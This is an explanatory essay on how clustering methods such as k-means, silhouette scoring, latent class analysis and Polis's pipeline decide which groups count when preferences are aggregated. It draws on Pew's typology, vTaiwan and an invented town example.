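# Who Counts as a Group When Preferences Are Aggregated by Clustering

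## How clustering turns recorded preferences into groups

Preference aggregation turns what many people want into a single result, such as a budget, a ranked list of proposals or a set of rules for a chatbot. Familiar methods count individuals, while newer ones first sort people into groups and then give each group some weight of its own. Some online consultations work this way, as do some systems that recommend content or train AI models on human judgements. A clustering algorithm usually does the sorting, grouping people whose recorded preferences are similar.

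Requiring support from each group is appealing because it protects minorities. In a plain count, 51 people out of a hundred can outvote the other 49 on every item, and this requirement stops that. But it protects only the people whom the procedure treats as a group, and people rarely decide outright what the groups are. The groups result from several technical settings, each of which looks like a detail. A *cluster* is a set of people whom an algorithm places together because their recorded preferences are similar. A *constituency* is a group that a decision procedure recognises and to which it gives a weight, a veto or a representative. Systems that aggregate preferences by clustering turn clusters into constituencies, often without anyone mentioning it.

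### Statements, votes and blanks

On Polis, an open-source consultation platform, participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and may add their own. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had written a median of 23 statements before voting began. The statements are the *features*, the recorded items on which the algorithm compares people, so it cannot detect a disagreement that no statement covers.

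The votes go into a *preference matrix*, a table with one row per person and one column per item. In an invented town, a hundred residents vote agree (+1) or disagree (−1) on ten statements. Fifty of them belong to bloc A, forty to bloc B and ten to bloc C. A and C vote alike, against B, on the statements about transport. The other statements concern access for disabled people, and on those A and B vote alike, against C. Members of a bloc vote identically, which no real population does; noise is introduced later.

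Real matrices also have many blanks, because nobody reads several hundred statements. Many algorithms cannot handle blanks, so the software fills them in. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, notes that Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, and objects that this attributes to participants attitudes they never agreed to. Suppose one member of C in the town never reaches a certain access statement. The other nine members voted +1 and the ninety people outside C voted −1, so the software fills the blank with about −0.8, which is close to how A and B voted.

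### Distance and the flat map

The algorithm next measures how far apart each two people are, usually by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries in each column. For complete votes of +1 and −1, the squared distance is four times the number of statements on which the two people disagree. Every column counts equally, so five near-identical statements about bus lanes count five times.

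Analysts can change that by rescaling the columns. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of language models in democratic discourse, grouped members of human citizens' assemblies by their ratings of various considerations. Its pipeline divides each column by its standard deviation, so that all columns have the same spread, then sets blanks to zero, which after rescaling is again the average. Rescaling gives lopsided questions more influence. In the town, a transport vote splits 60 to 40 and has a variance of 0.96, while an access vote splits 90 to 10 and has a variance of 0.36. After rescaling, one disagreement over access adds as much to the squared distance as 2.67 disagreements over transport.

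Many systems then compress the table. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces the many columns with the few directions along which people differ most, commonly two so that the result fits on a screen. This produces an *embedding*, which represents people as points in a space where distance stands for difference. Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for binary votes, and leaves open whether its objective has any democratic justification. In the town's case, PCA loses nothing, since the three blocs form three points, which always lie in a plane. But a fourth bloc with a topic of its own would need a third direction, and a flat map keeps only the two with the most variance. A topic on which ten people in a hundred dissent produces little variance per statement, so its direction is likely to be the one dropped.

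### What k-means does with a small bloc

The most common clustering method in this field is *k-means*. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes cluster. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and their cluster's centre. Because the algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution, analysts run it from many random starts and keep the best result. *The Deliberative Deficit* used thirty starts, with k fixed at 5.

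In the town, three clusters would fit perfectly, with a total squared distance of zero. With k=2, two blocs have to share a cluster. If blocs of sizes m and n lie at squared distance D, their joint average is nearer to the larger bloc, and everyone's squared distances to that average add up to mn/(m+n) × D. With eight transport statements and two on access, A and C disagree on two statements, so D is 8 and merging them gives a total of (50 × 10)/60 × 8, or 66.7. The other mergers give 320 and 711, so the best two-cluster fit puts C in the same cluster as A.

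| Transport / access statements | Cost of merging A and C | Cost of merging A and B | Cost of merging B and C | Clusters at k=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 66.7 | 711 | 320 | A with C; B |
| 4 / 6 | 200 | 356 | 320 | A with C; B |
| 3 / 7 | 233 | 267 | 320 | A with C; B |
| 2 / 8 | 266.7 | 177.8 | 320 | A with B; C |

C gets its own cluster only if access statements outnumber transport ones by more than 8 to 3. With ten statements, that means at least eight on access, and swapping a single statement can move the town from the third row of the table to the fourth even though nobody has changed their mind. Rescaling the columns lowers the threshold. K-means then separates C whenever access statements outnumber transport ones, so the 4 / 6 questionnaire is enough.

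A clustering can fit the votes well and still hide a group. In the first row, the total scatter of the votes around their overall average is 840, and the two-cluster solution that hides C leaves only 66.7 of it, about 8%, unexplained.

Which groups merge depends on their size as well as their opinions. The factor mn/(m+n) is always smaller than the smaller of the two groups, so merging a small group with almost any other adds little to the k-means objective. Ward's method uses the same calculation. As *Analysis of Ward's Method* (2019) describes it, the method starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that increases the objective least. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) gives an example in which this misplaces a sixth of the points. Three groups lie on a line, one with 4n points and two with n points each. The large group and its small neighbour are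 closer together than the two small groups are, but joining them adds 20n to the objective while joining the two small groups adds 18n, so Ward's method pairs the small ones. *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (Xiong, Wu and Chen, 2006) found that k-means similarly tends to produce clusters of fairly uniform size, so it handles a 60–40 split of the town better than a 90–10 split.

The groups that clustering finds depend heavily on k. With k=3, C appears as a separate group in every mix that contains both access and transport statements. Without access statements, C coincides with A, and without transport statements, A coincides with B.

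### How many groups

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, warned that partitioning methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like", and proposed a way to judge the result. Each person's *silhouette score* is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is their average distance to the other members of their cluster and b is their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the person is much closer to their own cluster than to any other, a score near 0 means they are about equally close to two clusters, and a negative score means they are closer to another cluster than to their own. To choose k, the number of clusters, the analyst averages everyone's scores for each of several values of k and keeps the value with the highest average.

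Rousseeuw tested the silhouette score on twelve countries, using political science students' ratings of how different each pair was. With two clusters, Brazil, Egypt and Zaire were grouped with the Western countries, and India was grouped with the Communist ones, with a score of −0.04. With three, Brazil, India and Zaire formed a cluster of developing countries. The average score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and three was the best number of clusters. *K-means*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, which runs Polis, describes the same procedure for choosing the number of opinion groups. But when Gelauff recomputed that number from the final votes of 112 conversations, he got a different answer in 42 of them.

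For the town as described so far, the silhouette score favours keeping C as a separate group. On the questionnaire with eight transport statements, the three true blocs score a perfect 1.00, since everyone is at distance zero from their own bloc, and the two-cluster version, which folds C into A, scores 0.92. But if each resident votes against their bloc's line on one statement in ten, at random, the three blocs average roughly 0.39 and the two-cluster version roughly 0.50. A rule that keeps the higher score then produces two groups, even though this is far less noise than most surveys contain.

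Part of the trouble may be how silhouette scores are averaged. Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024), in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, compared the usual average over individuals with an average taken first within each cluster and then across clusters. They built an artificial dataset with three groups of 100 points and one of 2,300. Only the average over clusters peaked at the correct four groups. When they cut the large group down to 100 points, both averages peaked at four. The standard score can therefore suggest the wrong number of groups when a minority is small.

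Counting clusters equally does not solve the problem. In the noisy town, two groups still score higher, about 0.51 to 0.37, because C lies close to A on that questionnaire. *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering* (2025) warns of the opposite error, in which a few tiny outlying clusters score highly and hide poor structure everywhere else. Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Composite Silhouette*, blend the two averages over many random subsamples, but they concede that it is often unclear whether a small local structure is a valuable subgroup or statistical noise. Resampling can show whether a group of ten people keeps reappearing, but not whether it ought to count.

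### From groups to an outcome

Clusters start to matter politically when a rule uses them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how Polis goes from a matrix of opinions to clusters, and then to a score called *group-informed consensus*. Polis calculates this score by multiplying the rates of agreement in all groups, so a statement can score low because one group opposes it.

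Suppose the town considers postponing the wheelchair ramp at its library. Everyone in A and B agrees, and everyone in C objects. If the procedure produces three groups, the score is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and the proposal fails. If it produces only two, B and a merged cluster of A and C, the same votes give agreement rates of 1 and 50/60, so the score is 0.83 and the proposal looks like a broad consensus.

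Recognizing a small group can also give it too much influence. If every group gets an equal say, clustering the 2 / 8 questionnaire with k=2 gives ten people as much weight as the other ninety. Whether that is a fair safeguard or an absurdity depends on the rule and the stakes, and the clustering step uses no information about either.

### Other methods, other groups

*Single linkage*, an alternative to k-means, starts with each person in a separate cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, regardless of how many people each contains. *Weighted Clustering* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2011) classifies methods by whether duplicating some of the points can change the result. Duplication never changes the result of single linkage, but it can always change the results of k-means and Ward's method, because however well separated the clusters are,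 some way of duplicating points makes these methods miss them.

On the 4 / 6 questionnaire, unscaled k-means puts C with A because C is small. Single linkage joins A and B and leaves C by itself, because A and B disagree on four statements while A and C disagree on six. With five statements of each kind, the two distances are equal and the software needs a rule for ties. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) discusses the same problem in Ward's method and gives the example of choosing the clusters with the smallest indices. Under such a rule, whether C is grouped with A could depend on the order of the rows in a spreadsheet.

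Single linkage does not reliably identify minorities as groups. With the noise restored to the 8 / 2 questionnaire, about nine of A's fifty members give C's answer on one of the two access statements. These members fall halfway between the blocs, so single linkage can join A to C through them in small steps. If the analyst specifies two groups, it may well put one voter with unusual answers in the first and everybody else in the second. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN identify crowded regions, where each point has some minimum number of neighbours within a set radius, and label stragglers as noise. If the analyst sets the minimum at twelve, the ten members of C count as noise however closely they agree, because there are too few of them to meet it.

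Some designers choose a method for openly democratic reasons. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), a field study in Taiwan and Switzerland, aimed to form like-minded groups so that marginalised people could talk among themselves before a mixed discussion. Its method projects participants onto two dimensions with PCA and cuts the map like a pizza, with equal numbers of people in each slice. It uses slices instead of k-means because k-means often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. But group size then no longer depends on opinion. If each slice held twenty people, C's ten members would share one with ten people from another bloc. That seems reasonable for arranging discussion tables, but it would be an odd way to allocate vetoes.

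### Kleinberg's theorem and the hope of a neutral method

With so many settings to choose, a method that follows from principle alone would be useful. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published a theorem that bears on whether one is possible. He considered any function that takes only the distances between points and returns a partition, including the number of groups, and he required it to satisfy three axioms.

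*Scale invariance* requires the groups to stay the same when every distance is multiplied by the same positive number. This looks reasonable because coding votes as ±10 instead of ±1 should not create or destroy a minority. *Richness* requires that every possible partition be the answer for some set of distances. A method that could never return a group of ten, for example, would exclude some partitions whatever the data. *Consistency* requires the groups to stay the same if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, since these changes only strengthen the evidence for the groups.

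No clustering function satisfies richness, scale invariance and consistency together, but single linkage can satisfy any two of them, depending on its stopping rule. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it fails richness. If it stops when the next merger would span more than a fixed distance, it fails scale invariance. If that limit is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance between points, it satisfies scale invariance but fails consistency.

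*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) disputes the common reading of this result, that nobody can define clustering or build a general theory of it. It argues that the problem lies in the consistency axiom, which requires more than the intuition behind it supports. In its example, a change of distances that the axiom permits rearranges six clusters so that a division into three becomes better than the division into six, though the six may be as good as before. *Clustering Redemption* describes the reverse case, in which one cluster tightens into two distinct parts but the axiom requires the method to keep them together. The town comes close to this case. Removing the noise brings A and C closer together on average and moves both away from B, and the silhouette score is then highest for three groups instead of two. Switching to three groups seems right, but consistency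 would rule it out.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore applied the axioms to measures that score how good a partition is. Consistency then requires only that a partition's score not fall when points within its clusters move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart, even if other partitions' scores rise more. They proved that the axioms are compatible in this form by giving a measure that meets them all. This measure, *relative margin*, takes the ratio of each point's distance to the nearest cluster centre to its distance to the second nearest, and averages the ratios. Relative margin also meets a fourth axiom they added, that the score must not depend on which individual each point represents.

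The reply is convincing about the theory of clustering but less so about neutrality. Several measures satisfy the axioms, and they can rank the possible placements of C differently. *Weakest link*, another of the paper's examples, divides the longest jump needed to connect the members of a cluster by the shortest distance between clusters. For both this measure and relative margin, a lower value is better. On the 4 / 6 questionnaire with two clusters, relative margin gives 0.08 for putting C with A and 0.26 for separating C. Weakest link gives 1.22 and 0.82, which reverses the order. The axioms don't determine which measure to use, so someone still has to choose.

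Kleinberg's theorem shows that no clustering method satisfies all three of these principles, so an analyst cannot defend a method as the only one that does. The theorem does not make every grouping arbitrary, and it does not apply to an analyst who fixes k in advance and so gives up richness. It also takes the distances as given, although someone has already written the statements, filled in the blanks and chosen the scale. If none of the ten statements mentions access for disabled people, C sits on exactly the same point as A, and no method can distinguish them.

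## Survey typologies: how many kinds of voter there are

The invented town has three blocs because the example was built that way. A real public has no preset number of blocs, so polling organisations that divide one into named types have to choose the number themselves. The Pew Research Center's political typology, the longest-running American attempt, dates from 1987 and reached its ninth edition in June 2026. A typology gives nobody a vote or a veto, but Pew publishes much of its method, so readers can see much of how it chooses the number of types.

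### Pew's nine groups

*Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) divides the American public into nine groups, using 10,357 adults' answers to questions about government, immigration, religion and other subjects. The groups range in size from the Leftward Progressives, at 7% of the public, to the Order and Opportunity Left, at 18%.

The method is weighted k-medoids, which is like k-means except that the centre of each cluster is an actual respondent instead of an average. According to the appendix to Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026), the analysts tried several numbers of groups and looked for groups that were cohesive, distinct and "large enough in size to be analytically practical". That last condition rules out small minorities in advance. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points for the type with the fewest respondents,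 571 people. A type covering 1% of the public would have about a hundred respondents and, by the same calculation, a margin of about 13 points. A pollster has good reason to avoid such a wide margin, but that reason depends on the size of the survey, not on how closely those hundred people agree.

The 2021 edition also had nine groups, but none of their names survived into 2026. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2021) used 27 items, two of which asked people to rate their feelings towards the parties. The 2026 edition used 30 items and dropped those ratings, so warmth towards a party no longer separates people directly. It also changed the coding of 12 five-point questions, widening the gap between the middle answer and the answers on either side, which pushes people with opposite views further apart. The Democratic Mainstays of 2021 are gone and the Order and Opportunity Left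 is new, but the cause could be the public, the questions or the coding, and the two lists of names don't show which. Libertarians appear as a type only in the 1994 and 2011 editions.

Pew also decides whose answers shape the groups. Until 2017 it set aside "Bystanders", adults who were not registered to vote and took little interest in politics. In 2021 it built the clusters from registered voters only, and in 2026 from registered voters plus people who follow government at least some of the time. It then assigned everyone else to the nearest existing group. Pew explains that less engaged people have less common patterns of attitudes, and that leaving them out sharpened the distinctions between groups. This seems reasonable for describing the electorate, but if the groups had votes, the people least like the others would have had no part in deciding which groups exist.

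A Pew Research Center post (2021) describes the search for the 2021 edition in unusual detail. Bradley Jones, who ran it, considered ten algorithms, about 50 possible measures and solutions with six to eleven groups. He puts the number of ways to combine an algorithm with 20 of the 50 measures at about 4.7 trillion, but the correct figure is about 470 trillion. Jones ran an automated search over a weekend, scoring each solution by how well it explained opinions not used in the clustering, such as approval of President Biden. The search produced nothing usable, but it showed which measures contributed little. The team then looked through hundreds of solutions and argued over them on video calls.

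Jones found it reassuring that almost all the models resembled one another. This resemblance is some evidence that the broad pattern is in the data, but weaker evidence for the exact borders between groups, since the appendices to both editions warn that decisions along the way "can have a dramatic impact" on the result.

### Seven tribes from other questions

Hawkins, Yudkin and colleagues (2018), in *Hidden Tribes*, sorted the same country into seven types for More in Common, an organisation that works against polarisation. They used 58 questions about core beliefs and behaviour, such as parenting style, perception of threat and personal responsibility. They left out current political issues and demographic traits so they could test whether the types predicted opinions on those issues.

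| | Pew 2021 | Pew 2026 | Hidden Tribes 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 27 | 30 | 58 |
| Subject of the items | Social and political values, feelings towards the parties | Social and political values | Core beliefs and behaviour |
| Method | Weighted k-medoids | Weighted k-medoids | Hierarchical clustering |
| Number of types | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Grounds for the number | Cohesion, distinctness, workable size | Cohesion, distinctness, workable size | Distinctness, similarity within types |

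More in Common says there is no "correct" number of groupings. With more than seven, some tribes would have been hard to tell apart, and with fewer, some would have included people too different to share a label. Both limits depend on a judgement about how much difference matters. Ruy Teixeira, a researcher at the Center for American Progress, told Medill that the method was not a statistical analysis and that the groupings were subjective. The first claim looks wrong, since hierarchical clustering is a statistical method, but More in Common more or less concedes that the groupings are subjective.

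The two typologies agree most closely about the left. Hidden Tribes puts Progressive Activists at 8% of the public, close to Pew's Leftward Progressives at 7%. They agree much less about people who pay little attention to politics. The Politically Disengaged are the largest tribe, at 26%, while Pew's Tuned-Out Middle is 9%. The surveys were conducted seven years apart with different questionnaires, and the labels may not mean the same thing. Still, weighting groups by size would give the disengaged about a quarter of the total weight under one scheme and less than a tenth under the other.

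### Letting a formula choose the number

*Latent class analysis*, one of the ten methods Jones considered, is meant to give a less subjective count. It assumes that each respondent belongs to one of several hidden classes. Each class has a share of the population and, for each question, a probability of each answer. Within a class, answers to different questions are independent, so two opinions go together in the population only because some classes tend to hold both.

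If class c has share π(c), and its members give a person's answer to question j with probability p(c, j), the model's probability for that person's whole set of answers is

P = Σ π(c) × p(c, 1) × p(c, 2) × … × p(c, J),

with the sum running over all classes. Software looks for the shares and probabilities that make everyone's answers jointly most likely. It then gives each person a probability of belonging to each class, where k-means would simply assign them to one.

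Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. The usual one is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC:

BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L).

Here p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, n the number of respondents and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The analyst keeps the number of classes with the lowest BIC. With ten agree-or-disagree statements, each extra class adds 11 quantities (ten probabilities of agreeing and the class's share of respondents). With a hundred respondents, this adds 11 × ln(100), or about 51, to the BIC, so the extra class has to raise ln(L) by more than 25 to lower the BIC overall.

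The town's bloc C does not produce the required gain. On the noisy 8 / 2 questionnaire, separating C from A should raise ln(L) by about 7, plus a few points from fitting noise, so BIC selects two classes. If the town had a thousand residents in the same proportions, the expected gain would be about 66 and the required gain only 38. BIC would then separate C from A, even though the bloc's views and its share of the town had not changed. This is sensible as a rule of evidence, because a pattern among a hundred people is less likely to be a fluke than the same pattern among ten. But if the rule decided who gets a say, a minority's recognition would depend on how many people filled in the form.

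Criteria for choosing the number of clusters can also disagree on the same data. Mullick, Nourin and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia*, grouped 796,374 women by their social and household circumstances and tried every number of clusters from two to ten. The silhouette score was best at three clusters, while BIC, applied to a Gaussian mixture (a model much like latent class analysis, for continuous measurements), was best at ten, the highest number they tried. They reported six clusters because those groups were interpretable.

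### Resampling, and what a stable answer proves

Another approach is to test whether the same groups appear when the data change a little. The analyst draws a new sample from the original respondents, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. The algorithm clusters this sample from scratch, and the analyst compares the old and new groupings of the people who appear in both. The analyst repeats this perhaps a hundred times and averages the results for each value of k. Pew reported narrower checks. It ran each model several times because the order of the respondents can affect the outcome. This tests the software's search, but not how much the groups depend on who happened to take the survey.

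The usual measure of agreement between two groupings is the *adjusted Rand index*. It compares groupings by pairs of people, because cluster labels are arbitrary and "group 1" in one run may be "group 2" in the next. The index counts the pairs that both groupings put together, subtracts the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

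The index is not very sensitive to small groups. Suppose the town's three true blocs, of 50, 40 and 10 people, are compared with a two-group version that folds C into A. The three-bloc version places 2,050 pairs of people in the same group and the two-group version 2,550, with 2,050 pairs in common. About 1,056 common pairs would be expected by chance, and the maximum is the average of the two counts, 2,300. The index is therefore (2,050 − 1,056) / (2,300 − 1,056), or 0.80, which indicates that the groupings are very similar even though one of them is missing an entire bloc. An analyst who worries about minorities would do better to check each cluster separately.

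Stability also doesn't show that k is right, as the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg has stressed. In the noisy town, k-means with k=2 would separate B from the rest in nearly every resample, so the result would be stable even though it misses C. Given enough data, k-means keeps finding the same clusters whenever its objective has a single best solution, which can happen even when the points form a lopsided cloud with no gaps.

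Market researchers face the same problem when they divide customers into segments. Sara Dolnicar and Friedrich Leisch distinguish *natural* segments, which are separated by gaps in the data, from *reproducible* ones, which lack such gaps but recur across samples, and *constructed* ones, which have neither gaps nor stability across samples but may still help a firm plan. The resemblance among Pew's models suggests something reproducible, but it doesn't show that gaps separate the nine groups.

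### Two clusters by definition

Sometimes the research question sets the number of clusters. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether Americans had become more polarised. They took polarisation to mean division into two opposed camps, so they fixed k at 2. They used 14 questions on social issues, economic policy and racial inequality from ten waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, from 1988 to 2024. They compressed the answers to three dimensions with PCA and ran k-means from a thousand random starts.

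They then took three measurements on the original answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *Separation* is the average distance between the two clusters' mean positions on each question. *Dispersion* is the average distance between people and the mean of their own cluster, so a low value means high cohesion. *Equality-of-Size* is an entropy score that reaches 1 when the clusters split the sample evenly.

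Separation rose from 0.22 to 0.36, with nearly all of the increase between 2008 and 2020, while the other two measures barely changed. The left-leaning cluster shifted further left, and the right-leaning one hardly moved. The rise looks reliable because skipping PCA or keeping two dimensions gave almost identical scores, and the distance between self-described Democrats and Republicans grew over the same years.

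The finding is about distance, though, and is little help in determining how many camps there are. On the 8 / 2 questionnaire without noise, the invented town would score 0.83 for separation, 0.03 for dispersion and 0.97 for equality of size. It would look like a clear case of two cohesive and nearly equal camps, with no sign of C in any of the three scores. A low dispersion score can't rule out a small group that dissents on a few questions, because averaging over all people and all questions makes the effect of its dissent on the score tiny.

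A minority does get its own cluster at k=2 if its disagreement with the majority is the main division. In a second study, covering 105 countries, Young and colleagues found that less developed countries typically had a large culturally conservative cluster and a small liberal one. They acknowledge that k-means assigns everyone to one of the two camps, including people who would not normally count as belonging to either. They answer the objection that a country such as France has three blocs by arguing that a three-way division is something other than polarisation, perhaps fractionalisation. That is a fair defence of their measure, but it makes k=2 part of their definition of polarisation, so their use of two clusters is not evidence that America contains two kinds of voter.

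### Groups that could agree on a ranking

The methods so far group people by similarity. Ganz and Schiff, in *Subcoalition Cluster Analysis*, instead ask whether a group could settle on one ranking of the options. Their method gives each group a ranking and adds a penalty for every pair of options that a member would put the other way round. The penalty is the gap between the two ranks plus one. If the group ranks Alice above Bob above Charlotte, a member who prefers Charlotte to Alice adds 3, and one who prefers Bob to Alice adds 2. The algorithm finds the ranking with the lowest total penalty for each group, moves people to the group whose ranking gives them the lowest penalty, and repeats until nobody can lower their penalty by moving. It uses only the comparisons people made, so it doesn't need to fill in missing ones.

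They applied it to a 2012 survey in which Wikipedia editors chose up to three of ten problems that made editing harder. As a single group, the 1,416 editors in the analysis ranked colleagues who act as if they "own" articles as the top problem. When the editors were split into two groups, 690 complained mainly about such colleagues and the culture around them, while 726 complained about rules, the editing interface and access to research materials. The first group ranked two of the second group's main problems last. More active and more experienced editors were more likely to be in the group that complained about culture.

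In 2013 Wikipedia introduced a simpler editing tool, and established editors revolted. Ganz and Schiff argue that managers would have been more careful if they had known about the split between two groups. That argument relies partly on hindsight, and the groups agreed closely on some things. When asked to divide a $100 donation among priorities, they differed by only about three dollars. The two groups reappeared reliably when the data were resampled, with a stability score of about 0.9, but the score dropped sharply when a third group was added. The third group's main complaint was access to research materials. It may be noise, or it may be a real constituency that is too small or loosely knit to pass the stability test.

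The other case is the Baseball Writers' Association of America, whose members elect retired players to the Hall of Fame. From 2009 to 2012 the writers' public ballots showed no stable groups. In 2013 two appeared, and nearly every writer stayed in the same one across resamples. Barry Bonds and Roger Clemens, two of the game's greatest players, both suspected of using performance-enhancing drugs, first stood for election that year. One group ranked nobody above Bonds, and the other ranked 45 candidates above him. Suspected users had been on the 2012 ballot, but they had weaker claims to election and both groups ranked them behind seven others. The writers may well have disagreed about drugs already, but the disagreement became visible only when Bonds and Clemens joined the ballot, much as C can't exist without a statement about access.

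The split seems to have hardened afterwards. Before 2013, the previous year's votes from either group predicted a writer's ballot about equally well. After 2013, the predictive weight of the other group's votes fell by more than half. Ganz and Schiff interpret this as a loss of influence between the groups, though some of the drop may only reflect like-minded writers continuing to vote alike.

They also tested the method on simulated voters with known groups, against PCA followed by k-means. It produced lower penalties in every setting, as expected, since it minimises them. On the fairer test of recovering the true groups, the new method did better when people had compared only a small share of the options and members strayed moderately from their group's ranking. PCA and k-means did slightly better when the data were nearly complete and members strayed a great deal. Public consultations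 usually have many blanks, so the first result probably matters more for them.

### When types become blocs

The case for typologies is that readers can learn things from them that they can't learn from party labels. More in Common presents its tribes as a way to challenge familiar categories and says they are "not voting blocs". Pew's types show differences within each side. Kiley and colleagues report that 74% of the Order and Opportunity Left, but only 20% of Leftward Progressives, think it is very or extremely important to maintain secure borders. On the right, 53% of the No Apologies Right like it when politicians they agree with humiliate opponents, compared with 5% of the Pragmatic and Polite Right.

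News coverage often goes further. Fox 5 NY's *Americans split into 9 political groups in new research* says that Americans "really fall within nine political groups". Straight Arrow's *Not red or blue* tells readers who would rather talk about sports that they are "card-carrying" members of the Tuned-Out Middle. PBS's interview with Kiley, *Survey reveals political and cultural factions shaping the midterms*, calls the types "factions" in its title.

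Some of these types resemble factions. Ninety percent of No Apologies Right approve of President Trump's performance, and nearly all of them place great importance on secure borders. Other types are more divided. Members of the Pragmatic and Polite Right who voted in 2024 split 54 to 40 between Trump and Kamala Harris, so a party that courted this type as a bloc would be appealing to many people who had just voted for the other side.

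Giving each type an equal voice would favour members of the smaller types, as it did in the town. A Leftward Progressive would carry about two and a half times the weight of someone in the Order and Opportunity Left. The two most conservative types, together 21% of the public, would have two voices, but only one if Pew had merged them, as it does in its own summary under the name "right anchors".

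The types also don't record how much people care. Pew Research Center's *About the Political Typology* (2026) explains that its quiz assigns people to groups only by how close their answers are to each group's typical answers. Someone who feels strongly about one or two issues may therefore be placed in a different group from the people who share those views. In the town, a wheelchair user who cares only about access but agrees with A about buses would get A's label.

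## Polis: how an online consultation finds its opinion groups

Pew and More in Common wrote their own questions and published their types after the survey had closed. On Polis, participants write many of the statements, and the software recalculates the opinion groups while people are still voting. Work on Polis began in 2012, and its best-known use was in Taiwan. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the mass protests of the Sunflower Movement in 2014 led the government to ask g0v, a community of civic technologists, for a way to consult the whole country. The result was vTaiwan, which combines online tools with meetings in person. Its first test was how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber, and taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and others voted for a month in 2015. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account of the method,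 reports that the voters formed two groups, one for Uber and one against, and that both supported liability insurance and fair regulation. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* adds that the transport ministry then revised several of its rules.

### From votes to a map

Polis records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills the blank with the statement's average. When most people reject a statement, Polis therefore places someone who passes on it midway between the two sides, and someone who never saw it close to the majority.

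A person who has voted on very little has a row made up almost entirely of averages, which puts them at the centre of the map. To stop people from clumping there, Polis leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, a threshold that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. Gelauff notes exceptions for people who have answered every available statement and for very small conversations. In the Uber consultation, 1,238 people met the threshold. If Moats and Tseng's total of 1,737 participants is right, nearly three in ten were left out when the groups were formed. That may be typical, since a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and few came back for a second.

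The software also moves the remaining participants outwards. It multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on. Someone who has voted on 32 of 128 statements ends up twice as far out. This corrects the distance but leaves the direction unchanged, so in the invented town, a member of group C who had seen only transport statements would move further towards group A. Small and colleagues describe the correction as somewhat ad hoc. They also report a bug that weakened it in heavily moderated conversations, because the software counted statements that moderators had removed as if the person had voted on them.

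Polis makes the map with PCA, keeping two directions. In the Uber consultation, the first direction, roughly support for Uber versus opposition, accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second, which had most to do with regulation, accounted for 6.2%. Polis looks for groups on this map rather than in the full table of votes, so here it used about 28% of the variance. Much of the rest was probably individual quirks, but it would also have included the differences that set apart any small group with a topic of its own.

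### From the map to a number of groups

Polis runs k-means twice. The first run sorts participants into 100 small clusters, mainly so that the software has less data to send when it updates the map. The second run combines those clusters into two to five opinion groups, and Polis uses the silhouette score to choose the number of groups.

Gelauff found in the source code that the maximum number of groups is min(5, 2 + floor(count/12)). The count appears to be the number of points to be clustered, so 12 points allow three groups, and 36 or more allow five. Every conversation he analysed had reached the limit of five. The minimum is always two, so a public that broadly agrees about everything will still be split into at least two groups. The silhouette score could not select a single group anyway, because it needs a second cluster for comparison.

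Early in a conversation, each new batch of votes can change which number of groups scores best. Polis therefore adopts a new number only after it has scored best at least four times in a row. Each calculation also starts from the previous one's axes, cluster centres and running count. This is fast and keeps the map from shifting abruptly while people look at it. But k-means can produce different groups depending on where its centres start, so the final groups may depend partly on the order in which the votes arrived.

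### Four groups, then two

In a notice to participants, the organisers of the Uber consultation said the aim was to find a variety of groups and the opinions they shared, not to count people. *UberX 自用車載客* reproduces the notice.

A data scientist at the company behind Polis recalculated the groups for each day of the consultation, and Moats and Tseng compared them with the text of the statements. There were four groups on 15 July 2015, the first official day of voting, and three the next day. By 17 July, when people had submitted only about forty of the eventual 196 statements, there were two. There were still two at the end, in mid-August.

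A fall from four groups to two can reflect growing agreement or a public splitting into two camps. Moats and Tseng point out that the organisers' question, whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi firms, invited a yes or a no. The statements became an argument over Uber's merits slightly after the software had found two groups. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps hardened the division, but accept that the causation could run the other way.

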